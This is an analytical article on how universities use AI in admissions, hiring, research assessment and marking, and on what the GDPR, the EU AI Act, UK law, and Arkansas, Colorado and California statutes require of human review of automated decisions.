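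Reviewing all 900 files would defeat the purpose of the score, and the stakes of any single call are too low to justify it. It makes more sense to let students ask the adviser for a call and let lecturers suggest one. Someone should also check which students left without ever appearing on the list.

The same score would need much stricter treatment if a committee began to consult it about academic standing or scholarship renewal, because it would then count against the students it was meant to help. UTS has a useful safeguard, which requires a separate risk assessment and endorsement to use an AI system for a new primary purpose. A list of reserved decisions wouldn't help unless the committee realized that the score had become part of its decision.

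### Hiring and promotion

Oakland University allows AI to support "initial candidate screening" but not to make personnel decisions such as hiring. These two rules are consistent only if screening does not eliminate any candidates.

If software picks 20 of 200 applications for a lectureship and a committee chooses whom to interview and appoint from those 20 alone, the software has in effect rejected the other 180 applicants. Oakland requires human oversight of all uses of AI in human resources, so this process would probably break its guidelines, although a busy manager could easily read "initial screening" as permission for it. UWL's examples of decisions for humans include "interview outcomes" but not shortlisting for interview.

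AI can help screen job applications without rejecting anyone. It can check that each application is complete, find the stated qualifications, and point out the page on which a candidate describes her teaching. It can also flag applications that seem to lack an essential requirement, such as a doctorate, provided that a person checks each one before sending a rejection. This check is quick and will catch cases where the AI failed to recognize a foreign degree with an unfamiliar name. Ranking candidates by how closely they resemble past appointments can effectively reject people, because a tired committee will stop reading somewhere down the list. The department also may not want more people like those it has already hired.

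Screening software can also reject a strong candidate without anyone finding out, so the mistake doesn't affect how well the software appears to work. If it puts forward a weak candidate, the committee loses half an hour but discovers the mistake. The rejected applications therefore need more attention than the shortlist, where committees spend their time even though their later work would correct most mistakes.

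When there are too many rejected applications to read in full, a committee can read a random sample to estimate how many of those applicants it would have interviewed. If it reads 30 of 180 and finds three, there are probably about 18 in total. The sample is small, so the true number could be anywhere from about 5 to 40, but even 5 is a lot when there are only six interviews to give. Sampling doesn't help the applicants outside the sample, so a committee that gets such a result has to read the remaining applications or stop using the screen.

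Screening is harder to justify for promotion, because a department with four candidates can read four files. AI might list a candidate's publications or courses taught, which the candidate can check. Summaries of student comments or referees' letters are riskier, since a summary may turn a referee's faint praise into plain praise. Lander rightly reserves performance evaluation as well as promotion, because an annual review that a manager let a model write may be used as evidence in a promotion case three years later, when nobody remembers how it was written. Oakland's permission to use AI for "workload analysis" needs similar care. The analysis is harmless when a department uses it to divide up teaching, but it becomes part of a personnel decision when a manager uses it to choose whose job to cut.

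A university with limited time for human review should give priority to decisions about outside job candidates. Staff who are denied promotion can usually ask why and apply again, but outside candidates often get only a two-line rejection email, which gives them no way of knowing if something went wrong.

### Research assessment and grant review

Governments and funders, like promotion panels, have to judge the quality of research, but on a much larger scale. In the Research Excellence Framework (REF), expert panels grade the research of UK universities. The results inform the allocation of about £2 billion of public money a year, according to REF 2029 (2026), the organizers' announcement of their final guidance on November 11. *Final REF 2029 guidance arrives* (Roberts, 2026), a consultancy's summary, says the guidance limits AI in the assessment process to internal administration and leaves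 the judgment of quality to people.

The organizers do not expect to change this quickly. In Times Higher Education's *REF ‘not the place’ to experiment with AI assessment* (2026), Catriona Firth of Research England, which helps run the REF, cites the money at stake and says that even the REF after 2029 won't adopt anything radically different until it has been tested.

Each university decides which of its publications to submit to the panels. University of Liverpool's *Assessment, REF and KEF preparation* lets staff use generative AI to model possible submissions and edit drafts, but reserves every decision on quality, selection and submission for the university's own REF groups. Some other universities already use generative AI to assess research quality, according to Research Information's *Scepticism over increased use of AI in research assessment*, which describes the findings of *REF-AI.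 Exploring the potential of generative AI for REF2029* (2025), a report that the University of Bristol led for Research England. The problem is the same as with the lectureship, because the national panel can't assess a good paper that the university left out.

*Guiding LLM Peer Reviewers* (Preiss and Yang, 2026) tested how closely language models agree with specialists when scoring publications. It used 98 publications in the allied health professions that had gone through an internal REF-style review. Two to four specialists had scored each one from 1 to 4, and the researchers rounded the average. Across seven setups of three openly available models, the model's score exactly matched the rounded human score for 45% to 64% of the publications. When the researchers gave the model the human score as a guide, agreement rose to between 55% and 84%.

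Even the higher unaided figure is less impressive than it looks. Most of the publications scored around 3, so a program that gave everything a 3 would also have agreed with the specialists quite often. But the models tested are well behind the best ones now available, which may do better.

Preiss and Yang also measured how fully each model's report covered the points the specialists had made, on a scale from 0 to 1. Where a model had scored a publication too high, its report covered the specialists' criticisms at only 0.20 to 0.24. Overlooking faults leads to high scores, but even where a model had scored a publication too low, its report still covered the strengths at 0.76 to 0.79. The models were much better at finding the strengths specialists saw than the weaknesses. Another AI model measured the coverage, and no expert has checked its work. A human reviewer who starts from such a report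 will therefore get the least help with the weaknesses, which she most needs to find.

In the study, when the guide score led a model to raise its own score, the model's report also tended to become more favorable. A model's written reasons can follow from a number that someone gave it, so they are weak evidence that the number is right.

Times Higher Education's *Most academics strongly opposed to using AI in REF 2029* (2025) reports that the vast majority of academics in the Bristol study opposed using AI for these judgments, although senior staff were generally more supportive. *Pause for REFlection*, published by the British higher education think tank HEPI, nevertheless describes a broad consensus that the REF will come to rely more on AI, and suggests that it may have to become entirely automated to survive. Automation is attractive because paying experts to read so much is expensive,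 but the reading also trains the experts. Wonkhe's *Before we automate REF there are three issues we need to talk about* warns that if panel members do less of it, too few people may be able to check an AI system's assessments by the 2030s or 2040s. A university or funder that plans to rely on human review later therefore has to keep giving people practice now.

Grant funders are under more pressure to automate, because applications keep arriving. UKRI, the UK's main public research funder, wants to cut processing times by at least half by 2031. It promises to keep human judgment central to every decision, and its first step is a trial that compares AI's conclusions on past applications with the funder's actual decisions. No applicant can lose funding through such a trial, but the results will need careful reading. If a scheme had funded 15% of its applicants, a program that rejected everyone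 would agree with 85% of the decisions. Past decisions are also an imperfect standard, because reviewers make mistakes and a model could agree with them by making the same ones.

Estonia's research agency is considering a test of its own. Mari Moora, vice-rector for research at the University of Tartu, points out in *Prorektor*, a report by the public broadcaster ERR, that a human reviewer declares any conflict of interest and puts her reputation behind her assessment. Moora argues that if an AI system's output influences the funding decision, an applicant may find it hard to contest, because nobody can say which considerations the system relied on. She also fears that researchers will write applications to suit the algorithm. A trial on old applications can't detect that, because the applicants expected a human reader. The head of the agency replied that it had not yet decided anything.

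An error also does more damage in grant review than in the REF. A university submits many publications to the REF, so scores that are randomly too high or too low will partly cancel out, though a consistent failure to notice weaknesses will not. A grant applicant usually has only one proposal, and one bad score can get it rejected. The case for a human decision is therefore stronger in grant review, even though far more money depends on the REF.

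## What the law requires

A university can change its own policy of reserving admissions decisions for people, but it must comply with any statute that requires the same thing. A statute may also entitle applicants to an explanation or a review that the policy doesn't mention. For many other AI-assisted decisions, the law doesn't require human involvement, so universities can choose whether to reserve them for people.

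*Humans in the lead* (2026), which the London Office of Technology and Innovation (LOTI) produced with the law firm Shoosmiths, explains that human review has two roles in law. A person's part in a decision can determine whether it counts as "solely automated", and therefore whether special rules apply. The organization may also owe the person affected a review, usually after the decision. Arkansas has legislated only for a human decision beforehand and Colorado for human review afterwards, while European law combines the two.

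### GDPR Article 22 and the SCHUFA judgment

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts decisions based solely on automated processing that have a legal or similarly significant effect on someone. Refusing an applicant a place meets that standard, but moving a seminar to another room doesn't. European data protection authorities give university admissions as an example in their guidance on the article.

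The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) has treated Article 22 as a prohibition in principle, according to Bristows' *Who is making the (automated) decisions?*, although the article is worded as a "right" not to be subject to such decisions. A university can therefore break the law even if no applicant invokes that right.

Three exceptions allow an organization to automate a decision when this is necessary for a contract with the person, when EU or national law authorizes it with suitable safeguards, or when the person has given explicit consent. In the contract and consent cases, the person can still obtain human intervention, give their point of view and contest the result. These two exceptions fit admissions badly. A university can hardly call automation necessary when similar universities have people read applications, and consent means little if an applicant who refuses loses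 the chance of a place. A national law that allocates places by formula is a more promising basis.

Organizations used to have a simpler way around Article 22. They could argue that the software only prepared a decision and an employee then made it. The CJEU largely closed off this argument on December 7, 2023, in *OQ v Land Hessen*, usually called the SCHUFA judgment after the German credit agency involved. A bank had refused a loan to an applicant, OQ, after receiving a poor score from SCHUFA. When OQ asked how the score was calculated, SCHUFA described its method in general terms but withheld the details as trade secrets. It also argued that the bank, not SCHUFA, had made the decision.

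The court held that calculating the score was itself an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it in deciding whether to lend. It had two main reasons. First, a poor score led the bank to refuse the loan "in almost all cases", as quoted in Law360's *Major EU AI Banking Ruling Will Reverberate Across Sectors*. Second, TLT's *Schufa case CJEU rules on scope of Article 22* explains that there would otherwise have been a gap in protection. If the bank alone had made a decision, SCHUFA would not have had to explain the logic behind the score, and the bank could not have explained that logic because it didn't know it.

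Mondaq's *Algorithmic scoring and the CJEU decision on Shufa* describes the ruling as applying when banks base their decisions "solely" on the score. The court's phrase is broader and covers banks that draw strongly on the score, which a bank can do even if it also checks an applicant's income.

### An admissions score after SCHUFA

Suppose a Dutch university buys scores from a company that predicts whether each applicant will pass the first year. An admissions officer signs every decision. Of 1,000 applicants who score below 40, officers reject 990.

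This is very close to the SCHUFA case. The company calculates a probability from personal data, and a low one almost always leads to rejection. The company has therefore probably made automated decisions about these applicants and needs one of the three exceptions to do so lawfully. An applicant can ask it for meaningful information about the logic involved, and the officer's signature doesn't remove that right. Evidence from the university that officers read the high-scoring files carefully and reject half of them would make little difference, because the bank's treatment of good scores did not help SCHUFA.

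But a high rate of agreement doesn't prove that officers rely on the score, because if the model is good, careful readers who have never seen its output will reject many of the same people. The university could test for reliance by giving officers a random sample of low-scoring files without the scores. If they reject about 98% of the sample, the 99% rejection rate is weak evidence of reliance. If they reject 80%, the score is probably deciding the outcome for about 190 of the 1,000 applicants. The CJEU did not require such a test or set a percentage, so a court might infer reliance from the 99% rate alone. A university with such a high rate should run this test before someone sues.

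The SCHUFA judgment applies less directly when the university builds and runs the model itself. No outside company then holds the information needed to explain the model's output, so the gap in legal protection that worried the court doesn't arise in the same form. But the university still has to show that a person took a real part in the decision. It could not show this for an applicant ranked 7,212th whose file no one opened, so Article 22 would apply to her rejection even without the SCHUFA judgment.

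### The EU AI Act, step by step

The GDPR regulates the decision, and the EU AI Act of 2024 regulates the AI system that contributes to it. The Act divides duties between the provider, which develops a system or puts its name on it, and the deployer, which uses it. A university that buys marking software is normally a deployer.

The strictest duties that matter to universities apply to high-risk systems. The first step in identifying one is to check Annex III, a list of uses. In education, the list covers systems that determine admission, evaluate learning outcomes, assess what level of education someone should receive, or detect prohibited behavior during tests. A separate entry on employment covers recruitment, promotion and dismissal. It is unclear whether the list covers an AI detector that checks take-home essays, because the entry on prohibited behavior refers to tests.

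Article 6 exempts some systems on the list from the high-risk rules. The exception covers narrow procedural tasks, preparatory tasks, improvements to work a person has already finished, and checks for departures from earlier patterns of decisions. The system must not pose a significant risk of harm, for example by materially influencing the decision. The exception also doesn't apply to any system that profiles people, as Poudyal notes in Internet Policy Review. Profiling means automatically using personal data to evaluate something about a person, such as likely performance or behavior.

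If Ines Duarte had applied to a university in Vienna, some of the software behind her file would be high-risk and some might be exempt. The model that gave her a 58% chance of passing chemistry is high-risk because it profiles her. The essay score is probably high-risk too, because it influences the result. Software that summarizes her letters is more likely to count as preparatory, unless it also rates her character. Extracting grades from a transcript looks like a narrow procedural task, so the provider would probably treat that tool as exempt. But the exception depends on what a system is for, so it can cover tools that make damaging mistakes, as this one did when it dropped her second algebra result.

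The limit on profiling removes an exception to high-risk status, but it doesn't make every system that profiles people high-risk. A score that advisers use to choose which students to call may fall outside Annex III, even though it clearly profiles them. That would be harder to argue if the university used the score to decide who could progress to the second year.

Article 14 requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Those people must be able to understand a system's limits, notice when it malfunctions, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. The provider must also help them stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. The amount of oversight required depends on the system's risks, its autonomy and the setting in which it is used.

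Article 14 of the AI Act doesn't require a person to approve each decision. A university might satisfy the Act by posting marks automatically while a trained course leader watches for problems. This might still break the GDPR if the marks had significant effects and no exception applied. A university that has bought a system that complies with the AI Act must therefore also check whether the GDPR allows it to automate the decisions.

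Article 26 requires a university, as the deployer, to follow the provider's instructions and assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. The university must make sure that any input data it controls are relevant and sufficiently representative, monitor the system, and keep the logs under its control for at least six months. It must also tell people when a high-risk system makes or helps to make decisions about them. Article 86 entitles anyone significantly harmed by such a decision to an explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. Article 26 sets no minimum time for a review, so a university could train its officers well and still give them too little time for each file.

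Under Article 25, a university can also become a provider unintentionally if it changes the purpose of a system that was not high-risk so that it becomes high-risk. For example, a department that uses an ordinary writing assistant to grade final essays may take on the provider's much heavier duties. When someone substantially modifies a system that was already high-risk, Article 43(4) requires a new conformity assessment, the formal check that a system meets the Act's requirements. Changes that the provider planned and documented for a system that continues to learn do not count as substantial modifications. Poudyal proposes that universities apply similar logic to their own academic approvals, even where the Act doesn't require it.

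These high-risk duties were due to begin on August 2, 2026, but an amendment earlier that summer moved the date for Annex III systems to December 2, 2027. Article 22 of the GDPR already applies.

### The UK's test of meaningful human involvement

The UK kept the GDPR after leaving the EU, but on February 5, 2026, section 80 of the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* replaced Article 22 of the UK version, which covered automated decisions, with Articles 22A to 22D. Hogan Lovells' *AI and Automated Decision-Making in the UK (Part I)* calls this one of the most material departures from the EU's GDPR since Brexit.

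Under Article 22A, a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in it. The IPKat's *Rethinking creative fairness under the UK’s new automated decision-making rules* notes that anyone applying the test must consider, among other things, how far profiling produced the decision. An officer who sees little except a predicted pass rate will find it harder to show meaningful involvement than one who has read the application.

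The larger change affects decisions that fail the test. Erskine-Fox, in *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world*, describes it as a move from "ban-with-exceptions" to "allow-with-safeguards". A British university may now automatically reject applicants whose grades are too low if it has a lawful basis for using their data and offers the safeguards. It must give applicants information about the decision and let them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result. The National Law Review notes that the stricter rules still apply to special category data, which includes information about health. A university should therefore be much more careful about automating decisions on extenuating circumstances, since students often support those claims with medical letters.

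Under the new articles, a student whose mark came from software alone can demand human intervention. She does not have that right if a lecturer was meaningfully involved, although she keeps her other data protection rights and can still use the university's own appeal process. A university that wants to avoid the safeguards therefore has a reason to describe a quick click on "Confirm" as meaningful involvement. The student may be unable to disprove this without a record of what the lecturer read. Offering human intervention in both cases would be simpler and would avoid disputes over whether the lecturer was meaningfully involved.

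Guidance on what counts as meaningful human involvement is changing. The Information Commissioner's Office, the UK regulator, opened a consultation on updated guidance on March 31, 2026. Ministers can also make regulations specifying which arrangements do or do not count. LOTI advises that review should be timely, competent and more than a token gesture, which is sensible under either version of the law. But its May 2026 report still describes the old Article 22 as current. Universities should check the date and legal basis of any guidance they use. The new articles don't apply to decisions made before February 5.

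Students have also gained a clearer way to complain about how a university used their data. A statutory complaints regime began on June 19, 2026, according to Travers Smith's *UK's data protection reforms take effect* (2026). Organizations must acknowledge a complaint within 30 days and deal with it without undue delay. A complaint can correct the facts behind a mark, but it doesn't give students a new way to challenge academic judgment.

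### Arkansas requires a human decision

The United States has no general federal counterpart to Article 22, so the duties depend heavily on the state. Arkansas took the most direct approach with Act 848, the Arkansas General Assembly's *House Bill 1958* (2025), which became law on April 17, 2025. It requires every public entity, including public institutions of higher education, to adopt a policy on AI and automated decision tools. The policy must require an authorized human to make "any final decision" in the course of employment. The entity must also train its employees, set up a disciplinary procedure for violations and give the public a copy of the policy on request.

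The Act doesn't define a final decision or describe what the human should do before making one. It also gives the affected person no right to notice, reasons or an appeal. A student at a public university in Arkansas can obtain the policy but has no way to learn whether AI influenced her case.

The University of Arkansas System implemented the Act in its December 2025 policy, less than eight months after the governor approved the Act. The policy takes its definitions almost word for word from the statute but corrects a wording error in the central clause. As written, the Act requires a human decision regardless of which AI tool the employee recommends, whereas the policy refers to what the tool recommends. The policy also keeps some prohibitions that make more sense for email accounts, such as a ban on using AI to express personal political opinions to elected officials.

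The university system's policy follows the Act less closely on scope. The policy excludes academic use, but the Act has no such exclusion, and a lecturer who sets a final grade at a public university is surely making a decision in the course of her employment. It would be safer for the policy itself to require that a person make the final decision about a grade.

Even so, the university system did more than most county governments. The University of Arkansas Division of Agriculture's *Arkansas County Government Implementation of Act 848 AI Policy* (2026) found very little implementation at county level. Only one county it studied had passed a policy, and that county had used a template from the counties' association.

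### Colorado offers review after a bad result

Colorado passed a broad AI law in 2024 but replaced it before it took effect. The governor signed the new law, the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026), on May 14, 2026, and it applies to decisions made from January 1, 2027. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute Focused on Transparency* (2026) explains that legislators dropped the requirements for risk management and impact assessments. They kept duties to notify people. The 2024 law would have let people appeal an unfavorable decision to a human reviewer where technically feasible. The new law keeps human review and defines what makes it meaningful.

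The duties apply when automated technology "materially influences" a consequential decision, including one about enrollment, an educational opportunity or a job. The output must be more than a trivial factor and must affect the outcome, for example by scoring or ranking people. An organization must tell applicants beforehand that it uses such technology. If the result is unfavorable, the organization has 30 days to describe the technology's role and explain the applicants' rights. Applicants can then ask to have inaccurate personal data corrected and request meaningful human review.

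Under the Act, whoever conducts that review must have the authority to change the decision, training, and enough information to understand the system's purpose, limits and main factors. The reviewer must consider the available primary evidence and must not default to the system's output. This definition covers most of what a reviewer needs to be able to change a decision, but it doesn't mention time for the review. The organization has to provide a review only if someone asks for one, and only as far as is "commercially reasonable". Colorado therefore allows fully automated rejections that Arkansas would not, but it gives applicants far more means to contest them afterwards.

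If Ines had applied to a private college in Colorado, she could ask it to correct the missing algebra grade, even if she lived in another state. She could not require it to correct her essay score or the 58% prediction, because the Act excludes scores and predictions from the right to correction, but a human reviewer could still reach a different decision after reading her file. If the college had used AI only to summarize her letters, without any score or recommendation, the Act would probably not apply, because it excludes tools that solely summarize information for human review. For the same reason, it does not help a student whom a dean dismissed after reading a misleading summary.

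An October draft of Colorado's rules presumes that a score materially influenced a decision if the decision-maker saw the score and the decision matches it, according to National Law Review's *Colorado’s AI Rules Come Into Focus* (2026). An employer can rebut the presumption, but interviewing every candidate for promotion and reading their files is not enough to avoid it. This puts the burden on the organization, which has the records. The Colorado Department of Law adopted rules on November 19, and colleges should check that version before relying on the draft. An organization that refuses human review as commercially unreasonable must support its refusal with specific evidence, according to National Law Review's *Colorado Adopts AI Rules Covering Loan Servicing and Debt Collection* (2026). Relevant factors include the potential harm to the person and the cost of the review.

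Colleges subject to FERPA, the federal law on student records, can also meet the new duties through their existing procedures for records and appeals if these offer a reasonable way to request correction and reconsideration. This works well for enrolled students, but rejected applicants may be unable to use the student records procedures because FERPA gives rights to people who have attended an institution.

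The Act contains no exemption for non-profit organizations, so private non-profit colleges that do business in Colorado appear to fall within it. Public universities probably do not, at least in the state's current view. Mondaq's *Colorado’s Interim Draft ADMT Rules* (2026) reports that the Department of Law's cover letter of October 6 describes the Act as not applying to state and local governments. This reading may be wrong, because the FERPA provision refers to a "district" complaint process, and school districts are local governments. In May, Colorado Legislative Council Staff's *SB 26-189 Fiscal Note* (2026) also projected work to bring state agencies into compliance. Public universities that rely on the letter also run the risk that the department will change its position, which is easier than amending the statute.

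Enforcement of the Act may start after its duties take effect. Only the attorney general can enforce the Act, and the AI company xAI is challenging it in federal court. According to Moore & Van Allen's *Colorado ADMT Act Update* (November 27, 2026), xAI has 28 days after the final rules are adopted to ask the court to block the Act. The attorney general can't enforce it until 14 days after the court rules on that motion.

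### California protects university staff more than applicants

California has two new sets of rules, which apply to very different institutions. The first, regulations on automated decisions under the California Consumer Privacy Act, takes effect on January 1, 2027. Zweifel-Keegan (2026) stresses in *A view from DC* that these regulations apply only to businesses the Act covers. The Act covers for-profit businesses above certain thresholds, so it generally excludes public and non-profit universities but could include a large for-profit university.

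The second is the No Robo Bosses Act of 2026 (SB 947), which Governor Gavin Newsom signed on September 30. It becomes operative on July 1, 2027, and applies to public and private employers of any size, as CDF Labor Law (2026) explained before the signing. It therefore covers both public and private universities as employers. They may not rely solely on an automated system to discipline or dismiss a worker. If a system was the primary evaluator, a human must review and corroborate the decision, according to Office of Sen. Jerry McNerney's *The California tech bills passed in session’s final hours* (2026). The employee has a right to know that the employer used AI and can ask for the data behind the decision.

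"Corroborate" is a better word than "confirm" because it suggests finding support outside the system's output. If software flags a lecturer for dismissal because of low student ratings, a dean who only rereads the ratings has corroborated little. The dean would need something like classroom observations or a conversation with the lecturer. But the Act concerns discipline and dismissal, so it doesn't help someone whom a screening tool kept off a shortlist, or a student facing expulsion. A university that lets software choose which fixed-term contracts to renew might also argue that not renewing a contract isn't dismissal.

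The table leaves out California's privacy regulations because they do not reach most universities.

| Jurisdiction | Trigger | What the human must do | What the affected person can demand |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU, GDPR Article 22 | A solely automated decision with significant effects, which can include a score that others draw on strongly | Take a real part in the decision, unless an exception applies | Information about the logic; under the contract and consent exceptions, human intervention and a chance to contest |
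| EU AI Act, high-risk rules from December 2, 2027 | A high-risk use in education or employment | Oversee the system, with the competence and authority to override it | Notice that the university uses the system, and an explanation of a significantly harmful decision |
| UK, Articles 22A to 22D | A significant decision without meaningful human involvement | Intervene on request; stricter limits apply to health and other special category data | Information, a chance to make representations, human intervention and a chance to contest |
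| Arkansas, Act 848 | A final decision by an employee of a public institution | Make the decision | A copy of the institution's policy |
| Colorado, SB 26-189, from January 1, 2027 | Technology that materially influences a decision about education or employment | On request after an unfavorable result, review the primary evidence without defaulting to the output | Notice, an explanation, correction of data, and human review where commercially reasonable |
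| California, SB 947, from July 1, 2027 | Use of an automated system to discipline or dismiss a worker | Review and corroborate the decision if the system was the primary evaluator | Notice that the employer used AI, and the data behind the decision |

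## Marking and academic judgment

A statute may entitle a student to have a person review her mark, but courts and ombudsmen will almost never decide whether her essay deserved a 68 instead of a 62, because they treat that as a matter of academic judgment. This doctrine developed when they could safely assume that an examiner had read the essay. If software proposes the 62 and a lecturer accepts it, they may have no expert opinion to defer to.

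### Why courts and ombudsmen leave marks alone

In England and Wales, a student who has completed her university's own procedures can complain to the Office of the Independent Adjudicator (OIA), the student ombudsman. The Higher Education Act 2004 bars the OIA from reviewing a complaint to the extent that it relates to academic judgment, but doesn't define the term. The OIA's *Complaints we can and cannot review (Rule 4 and Rule 5)* defines it as "a matter where the opinion of an academic expert is essential". This normally includes marks, degree classes and the adequacy of feedback, but excludes most of the judgments academics make. The OIA can still review the facts of a case, the fairness of the procedure, the handling of evidence, possible bias, and whether an academic gave an opinion outside her own field.

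In the leading English case, summarised in *Clark v University of Lincolnshire and Humberside*, a student whose computer had crashed handed in notes copied from a published commentary. Her university failed her for plagiarism, and an appeal board then dropped that finding but gave the work zero. The Court of Appeal held in 2000 that courts could hear a claim that a university had broken its contract with a student. Clark could therefore sue over whether the university had followed its own rules, but the courts would not decide what mark she should have had. Lord Justice Sedley classed that question with religious and aesthetic disputes (quoted in Dickinson, 2025, *Academic judgement?*). He said any judgment of the courts on such matters would be "jejune and inappropriate" (quoted in Lawson and Glenister, 2015, *Is academic judgement now open to legal challenge?*).

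The boundary of academic judgment is not entirely firm. In *A Doctrinal Analysis of the Academic Judgment Immunity within Higher Education*, Perlen finds no single legal definition or test, although judges have applied the idea for centuries. Markers also disagree. In a comment under Dickinson's article, David Palfreyman, who writes on higher education law, recalls a judge's surprise that successive markers had given the same criminal law paper everything from a fail to a first. Dickinson adds that barristers and other professionals once had similar protection and have lost much of it.

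American courts reach a similar result by a different route. In *Board of Curators of the University of Missouri v. Horowitz* (1978), the Supreme Court held that a public medical school didn't owe a student a formal hearing before dismissing her on academic grounds. Seven years later, in *Regents of the University of Michigan v. Ewing*, the Court rejected the claim of a student who wanted to retake the exam that had led to his dismissal. According to the Los Angeles Times article *Court Curbs Second-Guessing of Faculty Rulings*, judges must show "great respect" for faculty decisions. They may overturn one only if it departs so far from academic norms as to show that whoever made it "did not actually exercise professional judgment". *Judicial Deference to Academic Decisions*, a review of the case law, describes courts deferring considerably in the decades since, often so much that the university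 wins without a trial.

An outside body, the National Board of Medical Examiners, set Ewing's exam. The court deferred to the faculty because they had reviewed his whole academic career "conscientiously and with careful deliberation", as quoted in the First Amendment Encyclopedia's *University of Michigan v. Ewing*. Courts can evidently respect a decision based partly on a score that no professor produced, as long as professors made the decision.

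### A student who suspected AI feedback

The OIA has dealt with a complaint closely related to AI marking. In case CS072506, summarized in its *AI and academic misconduct* (2025), an MBA student complained that the feedback on their dissertation was too generic to be useful. An AI detector had classified part of the feedback as AI-generated. The student wanted the university to reconsider the dissertation and give more detailed comments.

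The university said nobody had used AI, and that the comments looked generic because markers filled in a standard template. It also pointed out that the tone was the same in the passages the detector had flagged as in the rest. The OIA found the complaint "Not Justified". It thought the university could reasonably give more weight to the marker's account of how they had worked than to an unreliable detector. Two people had marked the dissertation, and an external examiner had confirmed the quality of the assessment.

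The OIA considered evidence about the origin of the feedback, which it treated as a question of fact, but declined to consider the quality of the feedback, which it treated as academic judgment. A student who suspects that software marked her essay can therefore have the OIA consider that suspicion, but not the mark itself.

It is hard for a student to prove that a marker used AI. The student in this case had only a detector score, while the university had the marker's testimony and could check its own systems. The argument about tone was weak, because feedback written entirely by a language model would also have a consistent tone. Unless markers are required to record their use of AI, complaints like this one will usually depend on whether the OIA believes the marker. Because the OIA accepted that no AI was involved, the case does not show what would have happened if the marker had used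 it.

### Would an accepted machine mark earn the same deference?

A university could argue that AI assistance does not change how the law treats marks. The 2004 Act excludes complaints that relate to *matters* of academic judgment, and the right mark for an essay is one of those matters, however the university decided it. Courts also don't usually ask how carefully a human examiner worked. Dickinson recalls academics complaining about workload models that allowed fifteen minutes to read, grade and comment on a 2,000-word essay. If a mark produced in those conditions gets deference, a lecturer who reads the essay with a suggested mark beside it has at least as good a claim to deference.

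The argument against deference is that an expert's opinion can't be essential to a mark if no expert formed one. Under the *Ewing* test, the question is explicitly whether someone actually exercised professional judgment. English law supports this argument less directly. A student who says "my essay deserved a 68" will probably still lose, but she can complain instead that the regulations promised her an examiner and no examiner read her essay. That complaint concerns facts and procedure, so the OIA could review it, and after *Clark* it might also support a claim for breach of contract. If she won, a person would probably re-mark the essay, and the new mark might be lower.

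Deference to academic judgment should depend on what the lecturer did. If the software proposed a 62 and she read the essay and agreed, the mark is her judgment. Second markers often see the first marker's number and are still considered to have exercised judgment. If she confirmed the mark without opening the essay, the university has only the software's output to defend.

A university might try to defend a mark produced by software by showing how accurate the software is. But marks are protected from review on the grounds that they require an expert's opinion, and the better the software marks without an expert, the harder that is to maintain. (American universities could still rely on academic freedom, which was one of the court's other reasons in *Ewing*.) A lecturer's faith in the software wouldn't help much either, because the OIA doesn't extend academic judgment to opinions outside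 an academic's competence, and a historian's expertise in history essays doesn't cover language models.

### What three universities allow

The University of Melbourne's *Using AI for student assessment and feedback*, an undated page of guidelines, lets staff use AI to support their evaluation of students' work. Staff must review the output and remain responsible for the judgment, and they may not use generative AI as the sole means of allocating marks. They need an associate dean's endorsement before they start, and they must tell students which tools they will use and let students opt out. Tools the university already supplies, such as the grading platform Gradescope, need no endorsement. The rules go back to at least 2024, according to the university's *GenAI for Assessment of Student Submissions*.

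Melbourne's guidelines require staff to review the AI's output, which a lecturer could do by reading the proposed mark and the reasons for it, without reading the essay. Her responsibility for the academic judgment implies that she should do more, but the guidelines would be stronger if this were explicit.

Sydney's rule is much stricter for summative assessment, meaning work that counts toward a final grade. The University of Sydney's undated *Should we use generative artificial intelligence tools for marking and feedback?* says that staff must not use AI to derive or determine these marks "at any stage". A human marker must also decide on the first version of the comments, after which an approved tool may correct the grammar or suggest further points. For formative work, which doesn't count toward the grade, AI may generate both marks and feedback if the tool is approved and students have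 given recorded consent. Human markers must check those results regularly, though not necessarily one by one.

Sydney's rule is easy to understand and would leave no doubt about whose judgment a mark represents, but it may also prohibit a useful check. Suppose a lecturer marks an essay, an AI system then gives it a very different mark, and she rereads the essay and finds a page she had skipped. Her new mark is better, but AI played a part in the marking.

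The faculty handbook at United States University allows AI to organize evidence under rubric headings or draft comments, but not to independently assign a final grade, decide whether a student passes or determine a student's competency. Faculty must still read the student's work, but they may look at the AI's output first because the handbook doesn't specify an order.

### How well models mark a coding exam

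The strongest results for machine marking come from a computer vision exam in Saudi Arabia. *Where LLM Graders Succeed and Break* (Habibullah, Alshoibi and colleagues, 2026) used 570 students' answers to three programming questions worth 35 points in total. Ten fixed pairs of graders marked the answers, with both members of a pair marking each submission independently. The researchers compared the marks from 171 combinations of model and instructions with the average of the two human marks. The best combination was off by 1.64 points on average, while the two humans differed from each other by 2.61.

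That comparison favors the machine, as the researchers acknowledge, because averaging two people's marks cancels out some of their errors. If graders' errors are independent and about the same size, a third, equally good grader would differ from the pair's average by about 2.3 points. The best model differed by less than that, and it also did better than an additional grader in the researchers' own test. But the researchers identified it as the best of 171 combinations only after seeing the results. Only six of the combinations they ran on the whole class did at least as well as the human pairs.

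A small change in the instructions could make the marking much less accurate. The researchers told each model to act as a harsh teaching assistant, award the minimum defensible score for flawed work, and never give partial credit for code that didn't run. After this, 14 of 17 open models (models anyone can download and run) were off by at least 8 points out of 35, and three of them gave almost everyone zero. Marking was similarly inaccurate when the researchers called the assistant "fair" and kept the other two instructions, so the harsh tone was not the cause. The ban on partial credit contradicts a rubric that awards it, but this explains only some of the failures.

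The leading commercial models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic became stricter under the same harsh instructions but kept marking sensibly. On a second exam, taken by 1,038 students in a machine learning course, the harsh wording made ten of the open models worse and seven better. Those seven had been too generous, so the harsh wording happened to cancel their error. A lecturer who tested her instructions on one exam could therefore draw the wrong conclusion about how they would work on the next.

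Any lecturer who wants rigorous marking might write a sentence like these with no reason to think it dangerous, so Melbourne is right to require staff to understand and manage the prompts they use. A reviewer might also catch the fault by reading the model's reasons. In two sets of results that the researchers checked by hand, 20% and 43% of the submissions given a zero had comments listing partial credit, a contradiction that a reviewer who looked only at the scores would have missed.

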